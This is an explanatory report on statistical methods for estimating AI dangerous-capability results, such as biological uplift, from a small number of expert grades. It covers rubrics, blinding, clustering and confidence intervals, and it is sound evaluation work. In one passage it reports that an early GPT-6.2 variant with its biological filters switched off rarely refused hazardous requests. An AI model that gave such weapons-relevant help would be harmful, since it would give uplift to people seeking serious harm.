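# Estimating dangerous AI capabilities from a small number of expert grades

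## What is estimated, and why experts have to grade it

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model could help someone cause serious harm, for instance by supplying workable instructions for a biological weapon. Developers run these tests before they release a model, and some give outside organisations early access to run their own. In some biology and chemistry tests, the model writes a complete laboratory plan, and a specialist has to judge whether it would work. There are few specialists and they grade slowly, so evaluators have them grade a small share of the plans and infer the grades for the rest.

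### From a score to a release decision

The results are evidence about whether a model has reached a capability threshold, a level of dangerous capability at which its developer has said it will add safeguards or limit release. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, has two such thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help a person with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could stand in for the rare experts needed to develop a new one. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (2026), the published report on that model's tests, placed the model between the two thresholds "with some uncertainty". Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (2026) reported the same judgment about a model with only modestly different results. Anthropic released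 that model with the biological safeguards it had already applied to the Fable models.

Turning a score into a verdict takes a good deal of judgment, and better statistics will not supply a threshold where none has been set. When Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5.2 in late 2026, teams worked on hard scenarios with the model's help and graders scored their reports. No report has yet scored above 3 out of 10 on feasibility, and Anthropic decided that the model had not reached CB-2. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), agreed with the decision but complained that nobody had said what higher score would have changed it. Similarly, Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, quotes OpenAI on a new test of simulated laboratory work, for which the company does not yet have a threshold for concerning uplift (how much more a person achieves with the model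 than without it).

Ho and Berg (2025) argue in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* that a poor result on a biology benchmark is good evidence of low risk, while a good result is highly ambiguous. Anthropic strengthened its protections for Claude Opus 4 in 2025 because it could no longer clearly rule out that the model was dangerous, though it had not shown that it was. A developer in that position needs to know how high the true figure could plausibly be, which a best guess alone does not show.

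### Why no answer key will do

Multiple-choice tests are cheap, and a program can mark them in seconds. But Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen, drawing on their work at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, point out in *Early Insights from Developing Question-Answer Evaluations for Frontier AI* that a model can reach the right option by eliminating the wrong ones. Their colleagues Pencharz, Flesch and Sandbrink add in *Long-Form Tasks* that short questions measure what a model knows but not whether it can plan, which a person following instructions depends on. Ho and Berg also found that by mid-2025 models scored close to the maximum on most public multiple-choice tests in biology, so the scores no longer distinguish between models.

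In one harmless example of a long-form task, from AISI, the model has to explain how to make a petunia resistant to a pesticide without letting the modification spread to other plants. Pencharz and colleagues expect a good answer to take more than 3,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), about ten times the length of an ordinary answer. Many methods would work, and a competent scientist would choose among them by cost, equipment and habit. A program can grade a hacking test by checking whether the model retrieved a hidden string, but a laboratory plan has no such string to check for.

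Biologists have built tasks that a program can check, mostly by asking for the end result of a data analysis. *scBench-Long* (2026), one such benchmark, describes the resulting grades as stable but sparse. A model can solve most of the subproblems and still fail, and the program also fails some valid answers that the benchmark's designers did not foresee. OpenAI's Bio-Probe, which Turner also describes, asks a model to predict whether an experiment will support a hypothesis, then checks its predictions against 21 unpublished results from seven academics. However, predicting a result is a different skill from writing instructions that a stranger could follow.

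One could test the instructions on people in a human uplift study, where one group works with the model and another with only the internet. Pencharz and colleagues call this the gold standard, but also slow and expensive. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* describes an eight-week trial with 153 participants and five laboratory tasks, which is too much to repeat for every release. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the think tank RAND later went through the participants' transcripts and found that the models had often given wrong advice, according to a summary in Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*. An expert reader has a chance of catching wrong advice in fluent prose, which an answer key can't detect.

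Expert grading therefore falls between a quiz and a laboratory test. It does not replace laboratory testing. Pencharz and colleagues concede that written plans leave out trial and error, and that they do not know how well scores on such plans predict help with laboratory work.

### The price of an expert grade

*ABC-Bench* (2026), a set of biosecurity tests for AI agents, ranks scoring methods by how many results they can deliver. Full automation ranks first, followed by grading by a validated model. Scoring by human experts is reserved for "the worst case" because few experts are available. For one baseline in OpenAI's *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), 12 people with relevant doctorates and at least a year of laboratory work answered 52 questions. Two invited experts judged one exercise in the GPT-6.2 tests.

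Long outputs make expert grading harder. An expert would need several hours to write a perfect answer to one of AISI's long-form tasks, and checking someone else's answer takes less time but is still slow. Even with answers of 100 to 400 words, Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen judged it too expensive and time-consuming for experts to grade them all. They typically bought 50 expert grades per question set for each new system and left the remaining answers to an autograder, a language model that scores outputs with a rubric (the written criteria for earning or losing credit). This saves money, but *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed reporting standard, warns that an autograder can introduce its own errors.

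Time also limits how much experts can grade before a model is released. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), SecureBio received access to OpenAI's model on 26 October, delivered first findings four days later, and received updated versions on 6 November. Its final report was due by 13 November, and OpenAI released the model on 17 November. Those three weeks were too short for anyone to read a thousand laboratory plans, but the testing still led to a change. An early variant, with OpenAI's external biological filters switched off, rarely refused the requests in one of SecureBio's tests. After hearing of this, OpenAI supplied a variant that refused every one.

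### An invented evaluation

Suppose an evaluator runs a model 50 times on each of 20 tasks, producing 1,000 outputs. If experts graded every output, they would pass 200, where a pass is a grade at or above a level the evaluator set in advance as good enough to work. An autograder grades all 1,000 and flags 300 as passes, of which experts would pass 180. The evaluator can afford 100 expert grades.

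| | Autograder flags | Autograder does not flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts would pass | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Experts would fail | 120 | 680 | 800 |
| Total | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |

The evaluator sees only the bottom row. At an hour per output, filling in the other two rows would take one expert 25 working weeks, while the 100 grades in the budget would take two and a half. The autograder flags 90% of the true passes (its sensitivity) and leaves 85% of the true fails unflagged (its specificity). Yet four in ten of its flags are wrong, because there are four times as many fails as passes.

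For convenience, this report treats the expert grade as the truth until it discusses disagreement between experts. But SecureBio's *When AI outgrows our best scientists* argues that once models outperform the best scientists, those scientists can no longer supply the right answers.

### Four things the evaluator might want to know

An estimand is the exact quantity an evaluation is meant to estimate. The same 1,000 outputs can help estimate at least four such quantities, and it's easy to report one while meaning another.

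The simplest quantity is the pass rate on the fixed set of tasks, which is the share of outputs on these 20 tasks that experts would pass. In the example it is 20%. *New Report* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, calls performance on a fixed set of questions "benchmark accuracy".

The 20 tasks matter mainly as a sample from a wider family of similar tasks. NIST calls the pass rate on that family "generalized accuracy". Its margin of error is wider than that of the pass rate on the 20 tasks themselves, since a different 20 could have been easier or harder. Grading all 1,000 outputs would not remove this uncertainty, because the outputs still come from only 20 tasks. If all the passes came from four tasks, another 20 might easily contain two such tasks, or six. Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) handles this by assuming that the questions are a random draw from an unseen,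 infinite population. That is a big assumption for long-form tasks, because experts write them by hand and there are few of them. AISI had developed only a handful when Pencharz and colleagues wrote.

A determined user can also try more than once, so the chance that at least one of *k* attempts passes is a natural quantity to estimate. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen average over five answers per question but note that, under some accounts of the risk, the best answer may be more informative than the average. The average pass rate and the chance of at least one pass can rank models in opposite orders. Suppose model A always passes 10 of 20 tasks and never passes the other 10, while model B has a 20% chance of passing each task. A's pass rate is 50% and B's is 20%. With ten independent attempts per task, A still passes half the tasks. B fails all ten attempts at a task with probability 0.8¹⁰, or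 about 11%, so it passes at least once on about 89% of them. B is already ahead at four attempts, with 59%.

If a task has pass probability *p*, the chance of at least one pass in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. The evaluator computes this for each task and then averages over tasks. Putting the average pass rate into the formula instead gives the wrong answer unless all tasks are equally hard. The 200 passes in the invented evaluation could be 50 on each of four tasks or 10 on each of 20. Ten new attempts per task would produce at least one pass on about 20% of tasks in the first case and 89% in the second.

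How much the 89% matters depends on whether the user can tell which attempts work. A novice who picks an attempt at random gets a working plan 20% of the time, or 60% if they pick at random from those the autograder flags in the example. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen warn that evaluators may make a related mistake by selecting outputs that score well with the grader and assuming they are better answers.

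Finally, the evaluator may want to estimate a difference, either between two models or between people with and without a model. When comparing models, it helps to run both on the same tasks, so that a hard task lowers both scores. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work in which this pairing made comparisons several times more powerful. Small gaps may still be due to chance. *evalci* (2026), a paper on software for such comparisons, re-analysed a public ranking of models and found that a third of the gaps between neighbours were not statistically significant.

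"Uplift" most nearly means a difference between groups of people, and that difference can change even when the quality of the plans barely does. In the Mythos 5.2 exercise that Mowshowitz quotes, graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Yet no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

### How an estimate goes wrong

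Suppose the evaluator wants to estimate the pass rate on the fixed set, and sends experts 100 of the 1,000 outputs, drawn at random. About 20 will pass, but one draw might contain 16 passes and another 25. Variance measures this scatter as the average squared distance between an estimate and its long-run average over repeated samples. Its square root, the standard error, is the typical distance, about 4 percentage points here.

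Bias is the gap between that long-run average and the true value. The random sample of expert grades has no bias, because its misses above and below cancel out over many draws. The autograder's figure of 30% is 10 points too high, and it would stay near 30% even with 10,000 outputs of the same kind. In this example, 100 expert grades estimate the pass rate better than 1,000 uncorrected automatic ones.

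A confidence interval turns the standard error into a range. The evaluator builds a 95% interval by a procedure that, over many repetitions, covers the true value 95% of the time. The evaluator can approximate it by going about two standard errors to either side of the estimate. With 20 passes in the sample of 100, that gives 12% to 28%. If the developer had promised extra safeguards for any model with a pass rate of 25% or more, the true rate of 20% would be below that threshold, but the evaluator could not rule out that the model had reached it.

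## How an expert grades one output

### From hand-over to score

Before an expert grades any of the 100 outputs, the evaluator should remove whatever shows where it came from, such as the model's name, the date of the run and any phrase in which the model calls itself an AI. This is called blinding, and it keeps the grader's expectations out of the score. An expert who knows that a plan came from the newest model might read it more generously, or look harder for mistakes. In an uplift study, the evaluator also has to hide which participants had a model to help them. Shuffling the outputs is sensible too, since an expert who has just read ten poor plans may grade the eleventh too generously.

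Blinding is rarely perfect. In OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), graders were not told which participants had used GPT-4, but answers written with its help tended to be longer and more detailed, so an experienced grader could probably have guessed some of them. The evaluator could rewrite outputs to hide such clues, but that might change the qualities the expert is supposed to judge.

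The expert reads the whole output, works through the rubric and notes a reason for each mark. "Step 6 gives no temperature" is more useful than a zero with no explanation, because a colleague can check it against the text. If a criterion later turns out to be wrong, the evaluator can use the written reasons to find the outputs that lost marks on it, without asking the experts to read everything again.

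Someone then checks the grade. In the GPT-4 study, a virologist with over a decade of experience in assessing scientific threats scored the answers, another outside expert confirmed the scores, and OpenAI ran an autograder as a further check. Confirming a score is a weaker check than grading the answer afresh, because a checker who can see the original score may be influenced by it. Evaluators need independent grades to measure how much experts differ. *STREAM (ChemBio)* asks developers to report who the graders were, how they worked and how closely they agreed.

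Some developers hand the grading to an outside firm. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), Anthropic used the consultancy Deloitte for an earlier trial, in which groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan. An outside firm has no model of its own to release, but it may still want to please the developer that hired it.

### A recipe that scores 90%

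Suppose the task is to write a recipe for a white loaf. The rubric has ten criteria worth one point each: the right flour, salt, the right amount of water, yeast dissolved in lukewarm water, kneading, a first rise, shaping, a second rise, oven temperature and baking time. One recipe gets everything right except that it calls for dissolving the yeast in boiling water. It scores 90%, but the boiling water kills the yeast and the loaf comes out too dense to eat. The rubric wrongly ranks this recipe above one that leaves out the salt, the shaping and the second rise, which scores 70% but produces a bland, dense loaf that is still edible.

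Giving the yeast more points would help, but only up to a limit. If the pass mark is 70%, one mistake can make an otherwise perfect recipe fail only if its criterion carries more than 30% of the points. At most three criteria can carry that much, because four would total more than 120%. Three may be enough for bread, but a long laboratory procedure can easily have more than three mistakes that would each ruin the result.

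The alternative is to give no points for later steps once an earlier one is missed. The GPT-4 study did this within each part of an answer because, as OpenAI explained, the more advanced steps could not succeed without the preliminary ones. Under this rule, the boiling-water recipe gets only its first three points and scores 30%.

### What each format measures

An overall rating is the simplest format. When Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, more than a dozen experts worked with it on threat scenarios. They rated its uplift from 0 to 4 and the feasibility of the resulting plan from 0 to 3. Each score had a written definition. An uplift of 2 meant the model saved an expert meaningful time, while 4 meant it offered insights few experts could provide. The median uplift rating was 2, and nobody gave a 4.

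Such a rating lets the expert mark a plan down for a fatal mistake that nobody thought to put in a rubric. But it doesn't show the expert's reasoning, and the expert has to notice the mistake. Several of Anthropic's experts found the model most helpful where the user knew least, and one cautioned that this might partly be because people struggle to spot errors outside their own field. Small panels add to the problem, since the median of three ratings is one person's rating. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside critique of the tests on a later model, points out that only three experts gave feedback on that model's help with chemical weapons.

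An itemised checklist breaks the judgement into small claims. *LifeSciBench* (Liu, Ho and colleagues) contains 750 life-science tasks with an average of 25 weighted criteria each. Each criterion was meant to test a single point that a grader could settle from the response alone. This makes the marks easy to check and shows where an answer is weak, but it also lets answers earn a lot of partial credit. The best of the five models tested, GPT-Rosalind, earned 57.6% of the points on average but reached the 70% pass mark only 36.1% of the time. On 109 tasks it earned at least half the points while passing on fewer than one attempt in five. An autograder did the marking, but experts adding up the same points would also give substantial credit to answers that fail.

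SecureBio's World Class Biology test has 96 questions on knowledge that only a handful of experts possess. A grader checks each free-form answer for things it must contain (required criteria) and things it must not (forbidden criteria). Forbidden criteria guard against long answers that pick up points by mentioning everything. A lenient grader might give the yeast point to a recipe that allowed "lukewarm or boiling" water, but a criterion forbidding boiling water would catch the error, provided the person writing the rubric foresaw it. The effect also depends on the scoring formula, which SecureBio doesn't give in its report on GPT-5.5, where it describes the test. If an answer loses only one point out of ten for a forbidden item, the boiling-water recipe would still score 90%.

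A grader can also count the fatal mistakes, meaning those that would each ruin the result. This format comes closest to measuring whether the plan would work, and it also gives some idea of how far a failed plan is from working. It doesn't measure how good the plan is otherwise. Whoever writes the rubric has to know which mistakes are fatal and which only waste time or money, and the expert has to check every step that could contain a fatal one.

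In a pairwise comparison, the expert reads two outputs on the same task and picks the better one. A strict grader is strict with both, so grader severity largely cancels out, which makes the method suitable for comparing models. However, the better output may still be inadequate, so the comparison can't produce a pass rate unless one of the two is a reference output that experts already consider just good enough.

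To compare how much each format yields for an expert's time, suppose that the hour needed for each grade in the invented evaluation consists of 40 minutes of reading and 20 minutes of marking a 25-item checklist. The marking times for the other formats below are also invented, and the pairwise comparison needs two readings.

| Format | Minutes per grade | Grades from 100 hours | What one grade yields |
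|---|---|---|---|
| Overall rating | 45 | 133 | A single judgement, with few reasons |
| Itemised checklist | 60 | 100 | 25 marks that show where the plan is weak |
| Required and forbidden criteria | 50 | 120 | Whether the essentials are present and the foreseen errors absent |
| Count of fatal errors | 60 | 100 | Whether the plan could work, and how much needs repair |
| Pairwise comparison | 85 | 70 | Which of two plans is better |

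Reading takes up most of the grading time, which limits how much time a shorter rubric can save. The checklist yields 25 marks an hour, but they all concern the same output, which counts only once in estimating a pass rate. An evaluator who wants only the pass rate may do better with quick ratings of 133 outputs than with checklists for 100, provided the quick ratings aren't much less accurate. The checklist's detail is valuable for other purposes, such as finding out why plans fail or settling a dispute between graders.

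An evaluator can use more than one format. After spending 40 minutes reading a plan, an expert needs fairly little extra time to both list its fatal errors and give an overall verdict on whether it would work. If the list and the verdict conflict, the expert has probably missed something or the rubric is incomplete.

### OpenAI's 2024 study

The GPT-4 study tested a model that is now outdated, but it shows how much the choice of score can affect the conclusion. OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with PhDs and professional laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university course in biology. Half of each group, chosen at random, had only the internet, and the other half also had GPT-4. The biologists used a research version that answered dangerous questions without refusing, and the students used the standard version.

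Each participant worked on five research tasks of roughly 20 to 30 minutes each, so the graders had about 500 fairly short answers to score. They scored each answer from 1 to 10 for accuracy (whether it included the key steps) and from 1 to 10 for completeness (whether it included the details needed to carry those steps out). They also scored innovation, partly to credit solutions that the other two rubrics did not cover.

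With GPT-4, mean accuracy was 0.88 points higher among the biologists and 0.25 points higher among the students. Completeness was higher by 0.82 and 0.41 points. OpenAI described this as at most a mild uplift, and none of the differences was statistically significant after it corrected for multiple comparisons. But it added in a footnote that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if it had tested only that measure, because no correction would have been needed.

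The study had about 25 people in each arm, so it could detect only very large effects, which is a reason not to read the result as reassurance. OpenAI also pointed out that standard significance tests mainly limit false alarms, but in this field a missed danger could do far more harm than a false alarm.

The averages are also a poor guide to how many answers would have worked. In principle, only a 10 for accuracy meant that the participant had got that stage right. OpenAI also counted answers that scored 8 or more, because it considered a near miss worrying too. More people reached that level with GPT-4 than without it on almost every task, though again the differences were not statistically significant. Four of the five tasks had few answers that scored 9 or 10, so the study provides little evidence about complete success.

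Completeness scores also depend on how much of their knowledge people write down. Language models write at length, while a person searching the web may find an important detail and not write it down. Some of the 0.82 points may therefore reflect better note-taking rather than greater knowledge.

### The virology protocol trial for Claude Mythos Preview

The Claude Mythos Preview system card reports a trial with a harsher scoring rule. Biologists with PhD-level training but no background in weapons or defence had 16 hours to write a complete protocol for a difficult virology procedure already in the scientific literature. The rubric had 96 points and 18 critical-failure gates. Failing any gate would guarantee that the whole procedure failed.

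Six people had only the internet, and the others had help from a Claude model. In five further runs, Mythos Preview worked as an agent, using software tools to produce the protocol itself. Anthropic used a version of Mythos Preview without its usual safeguards and included an earlier trial of Claude Opus 4.5 for comparison.

| Who wrote the protocol | Protocols | Mean critical failures, out of 18 |
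|---|---|---|
| People with Claude Opus 4.5 (earlier trial) | 10 | 5.6 |
| People with Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| People with Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview as an agent | 5 | 4.0 |

The group with Mythos Preview wrote significantly better protocols than the internet-only group, and better ones on average than the group with Opus 4.6, but no participant produced a complete protocol. If a pass required no critical failures, every group's pass rate would be zero, and pass-or-fail grades would have hidden the difference between 4.3 and 6.6 critical failures.

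Whether that progress matters depends on who is using the plan. A specialist might find and fix two fatal errors, but a novice who can't find them is no better off with two than with six. The amount of progress also depends on whether one compares the average or the best attempts. The best protocol from the Mythos Preview group had two critical failures, the same as the best from the Opus 4.6 group.

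Participants in the earlier Opus 4.5 trial could spread their 16 hours over four days, while those with the newer models had three days. People using Opus 4.6 made one more critical failure on average than people using the older Opus 4.5. That difference could be real, but it's hard to tell with ten people in each group and different deadlines. The gap of 1.3 between Opus 4.5 and Mythos Preview calls for caution for the same reasons. Anthropic also does not state in its account of the trial who graded the protocols or whether the graders knew which group had written them.

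Anthropic had decided to treat the result as notable if the group using the model averaged fewer than 1.8 critical failures per protocol, or 10% of the gates. The group's average was far higher. But an average is an odd measure here because it doesn't show how many plans were workable. If all 12 protocols had contained exactly one critical failure, the group would have met the benchmark without a single workable plan. If six protocols had contained none and the other six had contained six each, the average would have been 3, and the group would have missed the benchmark even though half its plans had no fatal flaw. For a dangerous capability, the second case is surely more alarming. Reporting the number of protocols with no critical failures alongside the mean would distinguish the two.

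The same system card reports that Mythos Preview scored 0.81 and 0.94 out of 1 on two automated long-form virology tasks, both above the 0.80 that Anthropic considered notable. These results don't contradict the protocol trial, because the tasks were different, but a reader who saw only the automated scores could easily think the model writes nearly finished protocols.

### What a grade on paper cannot show

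Even a protocol with a perfect score might fail in a laboratory. Anthropic warns of a significant gap between protocol and execution in its virology trial, because the work is difficult even for experts. OpenAI likewise noted that its 2024 tasks tested access to information, not physical success. An expert can judge whether the steps are right, but not whether a particular reader has the skill to carry them out. A grade can also be too low, since a skilled user may be able to fill the gap that made a protocol fail.

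Only laboratory tests can show how well experts' grades of written plans predict results. In *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, Cai describes work at SecureBio on verifying AI-generated protocols in real laboratories. The sample tested should include harmless plans that experts failed as well as harmless plans they passed, because testing only the passes would reveal wrong approvals but not wrong rejections.

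Wrong rejections are likely when a plan takes a valid route that the rubric's author did not think of. For example, a sourdough recipe uses a fermented starter instead of packaged yeast, so it fails the criterion about dissolving yeast in lukewarm water. It gets everything else right and scores 90%, the same as the recipe that kills the yeast. If a missed step forfeits all later points, both recipes score 30%. This stricter rule catches fatal errors, but it also magnifies any mistake in the rubric.

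Rubric writers can reduce the problem in advance. Liu and colleagues had reviewers check that each rubric asked only for things the question had requested, and that its answers rested on a verifiable result or on at least 90% agreement among experts. But agreement on one good answer doesn't rule out others, as with AISI's petunia task. The innovation score in the GPT-4 study was one attempt to leave room for unexpected answers. Innovation scores were consistently low, and OpenAI suggested this may have been because participants stuck to techniques they knew would work. An unusual answer could gain points for innovation and still lose points for accuracy.

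A simpler remedy is to let the grader flag an output as "valid approach, not in rubric" and send it to another expert. If both agree that the approach is valid, the evaluator amends the rubric and regrades earlier outputs that lost marks for the same reason. This takes expert time, but leaving the rubric unchanged biases the pass rate downwards, and underestimation is the worse error in a test for dangerous capabilities. The bias may grow as models get better at finding approaches that specialists did not expect.

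Outsiders can rarely check for this because evaluators have good reasons to keep rubrics secret. OpenAI withheld its rubrics because a detailed list of what a good answer contains is hazardous. SecureBio reports only summary statistics for its private tests and withholds solutions and scoring information even from the developers whose models it assesses, so that nobody can tune a model to particular tasks. *STREAM (ChemBio)* proposes that developers show sensitive details to an independent third party, such as a government AI institute, and publish a statement from that party. A specialist there could read the rubric alongside a few failed outputs and look for plans that should have passed.

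## Error bars from a random sample of outputs

Even with a perfect rubric, the evaluator learns only about the outputs that experts read, which in the invented evaluation is 100 out of 1,000. The likely gap between the pass rate for those 100 and the true pass rate depends on which outputs the experts read and how many different tasks those outputs cover.

### One hundred outputs at random

The simplest way to choose is simple random sampling. The evaluator numbers the outputs from 1 to 1,000 and has a computer draw 100 of them, so that every set of 100 is equally likely. The experts then have to grade the ones that came up. If they skip the longest plans because they are tedious to read, and long plans pass more often, the estimate will be too low however many plans they grade. (An evaluator can also favour some outputs on purpose, but then has to weight the grades afterwards.)

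The standard error of about 4 points given earlier comes from counting a pass as 1 and a fail as 0. At a true rate of 20%, the average is 0.2. A pass is 0.8 above it and a fail is 0.2 below it, so the variance of a single grade is 0.2 × 0.8² + 0.8 × 0.2² = 0.16. For any pass rate *p*, this works out as *p*(1 − *p*). Averaging *n* independent grades divides the variance by *n*:

standard error = √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) = √(0.16/100) = 0.04, or 4.0 percentage points.

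Because the error shrinks with the square root of the number of grades, halving it to 2 points would take 400 grades, or ten working weeks for one expert. The true error for 100 grades is slightly lower, at 3.8 points, because the sample covers a tenth of the pool and the results for that tenth are known. The calculations below ignore this correction. In a real evaluation *p* is unknown, so the evaluator uses the observed pass rate in the formula instead.

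### Why five outputs from one task are not five tasks

The 4.0 points describe the uncertainty about these 1,000 outputs. The error for the wider family of tasks is larger, because outputs on the same task tend to pass or fail together. If five plans for the pesticide-resistant petunia all pass, for example, the evaluator learns little more about other tasks than if one had passed.

When every task gets the same number of grades, the variance of the estimated pass rate for the wider family is:

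variance = between-task variance / number of tasks + average within-task variance / number of graded outputs

Between-task variance measures how much pass rates differ between tasks. Within-task variance measures how much outputs on the same task differ. A task with pass probability *p* has within-task variance *p*(1 − *p*), which is zero if the model always passes or always fails. For an estimate about just these 20 tasks, only the within-task term contributes to the error bar, because the tasks are fixed.

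Suppose the between-task standard deviation is 25 points. The 200 passes would give roughly this figure if the model never passed ten of the tasks, passed five of them 20% of the time, and passed the other five between 50% and 70% of the time. The between-task variance is 0.25² = 0.0625. The between-task and within-task variances must add up to 0.16, so the within-task variance is 0.0975.

| Design | Grades | Error for the tasks tested (points) | Error for the wider family (points) |
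|---|---|---|---|
| 5 outputs on each of 20 tasks | 100 | 3.1 | 6.4 |
| All 50 outputs on each of 20 tasks | 1,000 | 1.0 | 5.7 |
| 1 output on each of 100 tasks | 100 | 3.1 | 4.0 |

Nine hundred extra grades lower the error for the wider family by only 0.7 points. Experts have then graded every existing output, so the remaining 1.0 points in the third column are uncertainty about how the model would do if it ran the same tasks again.

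The first design also gives a smaller error than simple random sampling with the same number of grades. A random draw of 100 outputs might include two from one task and nine from another, and taking exactly five from each removes that variation. For the 20 tasks, this reduces the error from 4.0 to 3.1 points. Simple random sampling would need about 164 grades to reach the same error.

The problem can also be expressed with the intraclass correlation, the share of the total variance that lies between tasks, which here is 0.0625/0.16, or 0.39. With *m* grades per task, clustering multiplies the variance of the mean grade by 1 + (*m* − 1) × 0.39, known as the design effect. With five grades per task, the design effect is 2.56, so 100 grades give about as much information about the wider family of tasks as 39 grades from 39 separate tasks.

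Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured this effect on school mathematics problems, many of which were variants of the same template with the numbers or names changed. Scores on 100 problems from 100 templates had a standard deviation of 2.7 points across repeated draws. With ten variants of each of ten templates, it was 9.2 points. Intervals that treated the problems as independent were equally wide in both cases, so they covered the true score 99% of the time in the first case and 51% in the second. The spread grew by a factor of 3.5, more than the factor of about 2.8 predicted from the textbook design effect, because 100 templates were a large share of those available, which made the finite-pool correction substantial.

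To allow for clustering, the evaluator can calculate each task's pass rate and treat the 20 rates as 20 data points. In the example, their standard deviation would be about 29 points, and dividing by √20 again gives a standard error of 6.4 points. With 20 data points, a 95% interval extends 2.09 standard errors to each side instead of 1.96. An observed pass rate of 20% then gives an interval of roughly 7% to 33% for the wider family, compared with 12% to 28% from the simple formula. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* found clustered standard errors three times as large as naive ones on one reading test.

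This works less well when there are very few clusters. Qiu also tried resampling whole templates from the data, and with ten templates the resulting 95% intervals covered the true score only 85% of the time. When Qiu instead estimated the intraclass correlation beforehand, on other questions, and widened the naive interval accordingly, coverage rose to between 93% and 98%. An evaluator with few tasks could similarly estimate the between-task variance from tests of earlier models, as long as the new model's successes are about as concentrated in particular tasks as theirs were. But the same correction failed for the chance of at least one success in 16 attempts, where coverage fell as low as 76%, which is a serious limitation if the evaluator is worried about a persistent user.

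The evaluator also has to decide what counts as a separate task. If the 20 tasks cover only four laboratory techniques, and a model that can apply a technique passes every task based on it, the effective number of tasks is closer to four than to 20.

### How many outputs to grade per task

One output on each of 100 tasks looks like the best design in the table, but somebody has to write the extra 80 tasks. Suppose that writing a task and its rubric costs as much as ten grades. A task with *m* graded outputs then costs 10 + *m*, so a budget of *B* pays for *B*/(10 + *m*) tasks. Substituting that into the variance formula gives:

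variance = (0.0625 + 0.0975/*m*) × (10 + *m*)/*B*

Multiplying out the brackets gives a constant, a term that grows with *m* (0.0625*m*) and a term that shrinks (0.975/*m*). The sum is smallest when the last two terms are equal, at *m*² = 15.6, so about four outputs per task is best. One hundred tasks with one graded output each would cost as much as 1,100 grades and give an error of 4.0 points. For slightly less, 78 tasks with four graded outputs each would give an error of 3.3 points.

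Grading anywhere from two to eight outputs per task keeps the error within about 5% of the minimum. Grading one output per task makes the error 20% larger than the minimum, and grading 50 makes it nearly 80% larger. If the tasks are already written, the only work left is grading, so it's best to grade one output on as many tasks as possible when estimating for the wider family of tasks. The formula also assumes that new tasks are as varied as the old ones, so 80 variations on the first 20 tasks would add very little.

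In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) derive the same square-root rule and measure both variances for 16 models on 99 programming problems, with five runs per problem. About 80% of the problems either passed on all five runs or failed on all five, so more runs per problem, however many, would have narrowed the interval for new problems by at most 14% for the median model. In the invented evaluation the limit is 37%, because more of the tasks have middling pass rates. The limit for long laboratory plans may be closer to 14% or to 37%. Zhou and colleagues' result may not carry over, because they used a setting that makes a model's answers less varied than usual and checked the code with a program.

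They also pooled all 495 runs of each model as if the runs were independent. The resulting interval was about half as wide as it should have been for new problems and about twice as wide as necessary for the existing ones. The invented evaluation has the same problem on a smaller scale. Its 4.0 points is too low for the wider family of tasks and too high for the 20 tasks when each gets five grades.

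They argue for repeating runs mainly because it lets the evaluator separate the two kinds of variance, which is impossible with one output per task. They found two or three runs sufficient for this. *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (2026) also uses repeats, which allow a narrower interval when runs of the same task agree. For expert grading, a sensible plan is to grade two outputs per task, estimate the two variances, and then decide whether to spend the remaining money on grading or on new tasks.

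### Two passes in 20

The intervals so far use the two-standard-error rule, or normal approximation. This rule is based on the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent results approximately follows a bell curve. The bell curve fits poorly when there are few grades or the pass rate is near 0 or 1.

Suppose experts grade one output on each of 20 tasks and two pass. The observed rate is 10% and the standard error is 6.7 points, so the normal interval runs from −3.1% to 23.1%. A negative pass rate is impossible, but the upper end is the more dangerous error because it would make the model look safely below the 25% threshold from the earlier example.

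The approximation fails here because it calculates the standard error from the observed rate. When the observed rate is low by chance, the standard error is also too small, so the interval is both too low and too narrow. If the true rate is 10%, there is a 12% chance that none of the 20 outputs passes, in which case the interval has zero width. The nominal 95% interval covers a true rate of 10% only 88% of the time.

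The Wilson interval fixes this by calculating the standard error separately for each candidate rate. It contains every *p* for which the observed rate lies within 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) of *p*. At a candidate rate of 25%, the standard error is 9.7 points, so the interval includes 25% because the observed 10% is only about one and a half standard errors away.

The exact interval, also called the Clopper-Pearson interval, uses the binomial distribution directly instead of approximating it with a bell curve. It includes every true rate that gives at least a 2.5% chance of a result as low as the observed one or lower, and at least a 2.5% chance of a result as high or higher. At a true rate of 25%, two or fewer passes in 20 would happen about 9% of the time, so this interval also includes 25%.

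A Bayesian interval starts from a prior, which describes how plausible each pass rate was before anyone saw the grades. A uniform prior treats all rates from 0 to 1 as equally plausible. After two passes and 18 fails, Bayes' rule turns this prior into a Beta(3, 19) distribution, and the interval is the middle 95% of that distribution. With this prior, the evaluator can also say that there is about a 7% chance that the true rate is 25% or higher. A confidence interval does not support a statement like that. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) gives a similar calculation for rubrics with more than two possible scores.

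| Method | 95% interval for 2 passes in 20 |
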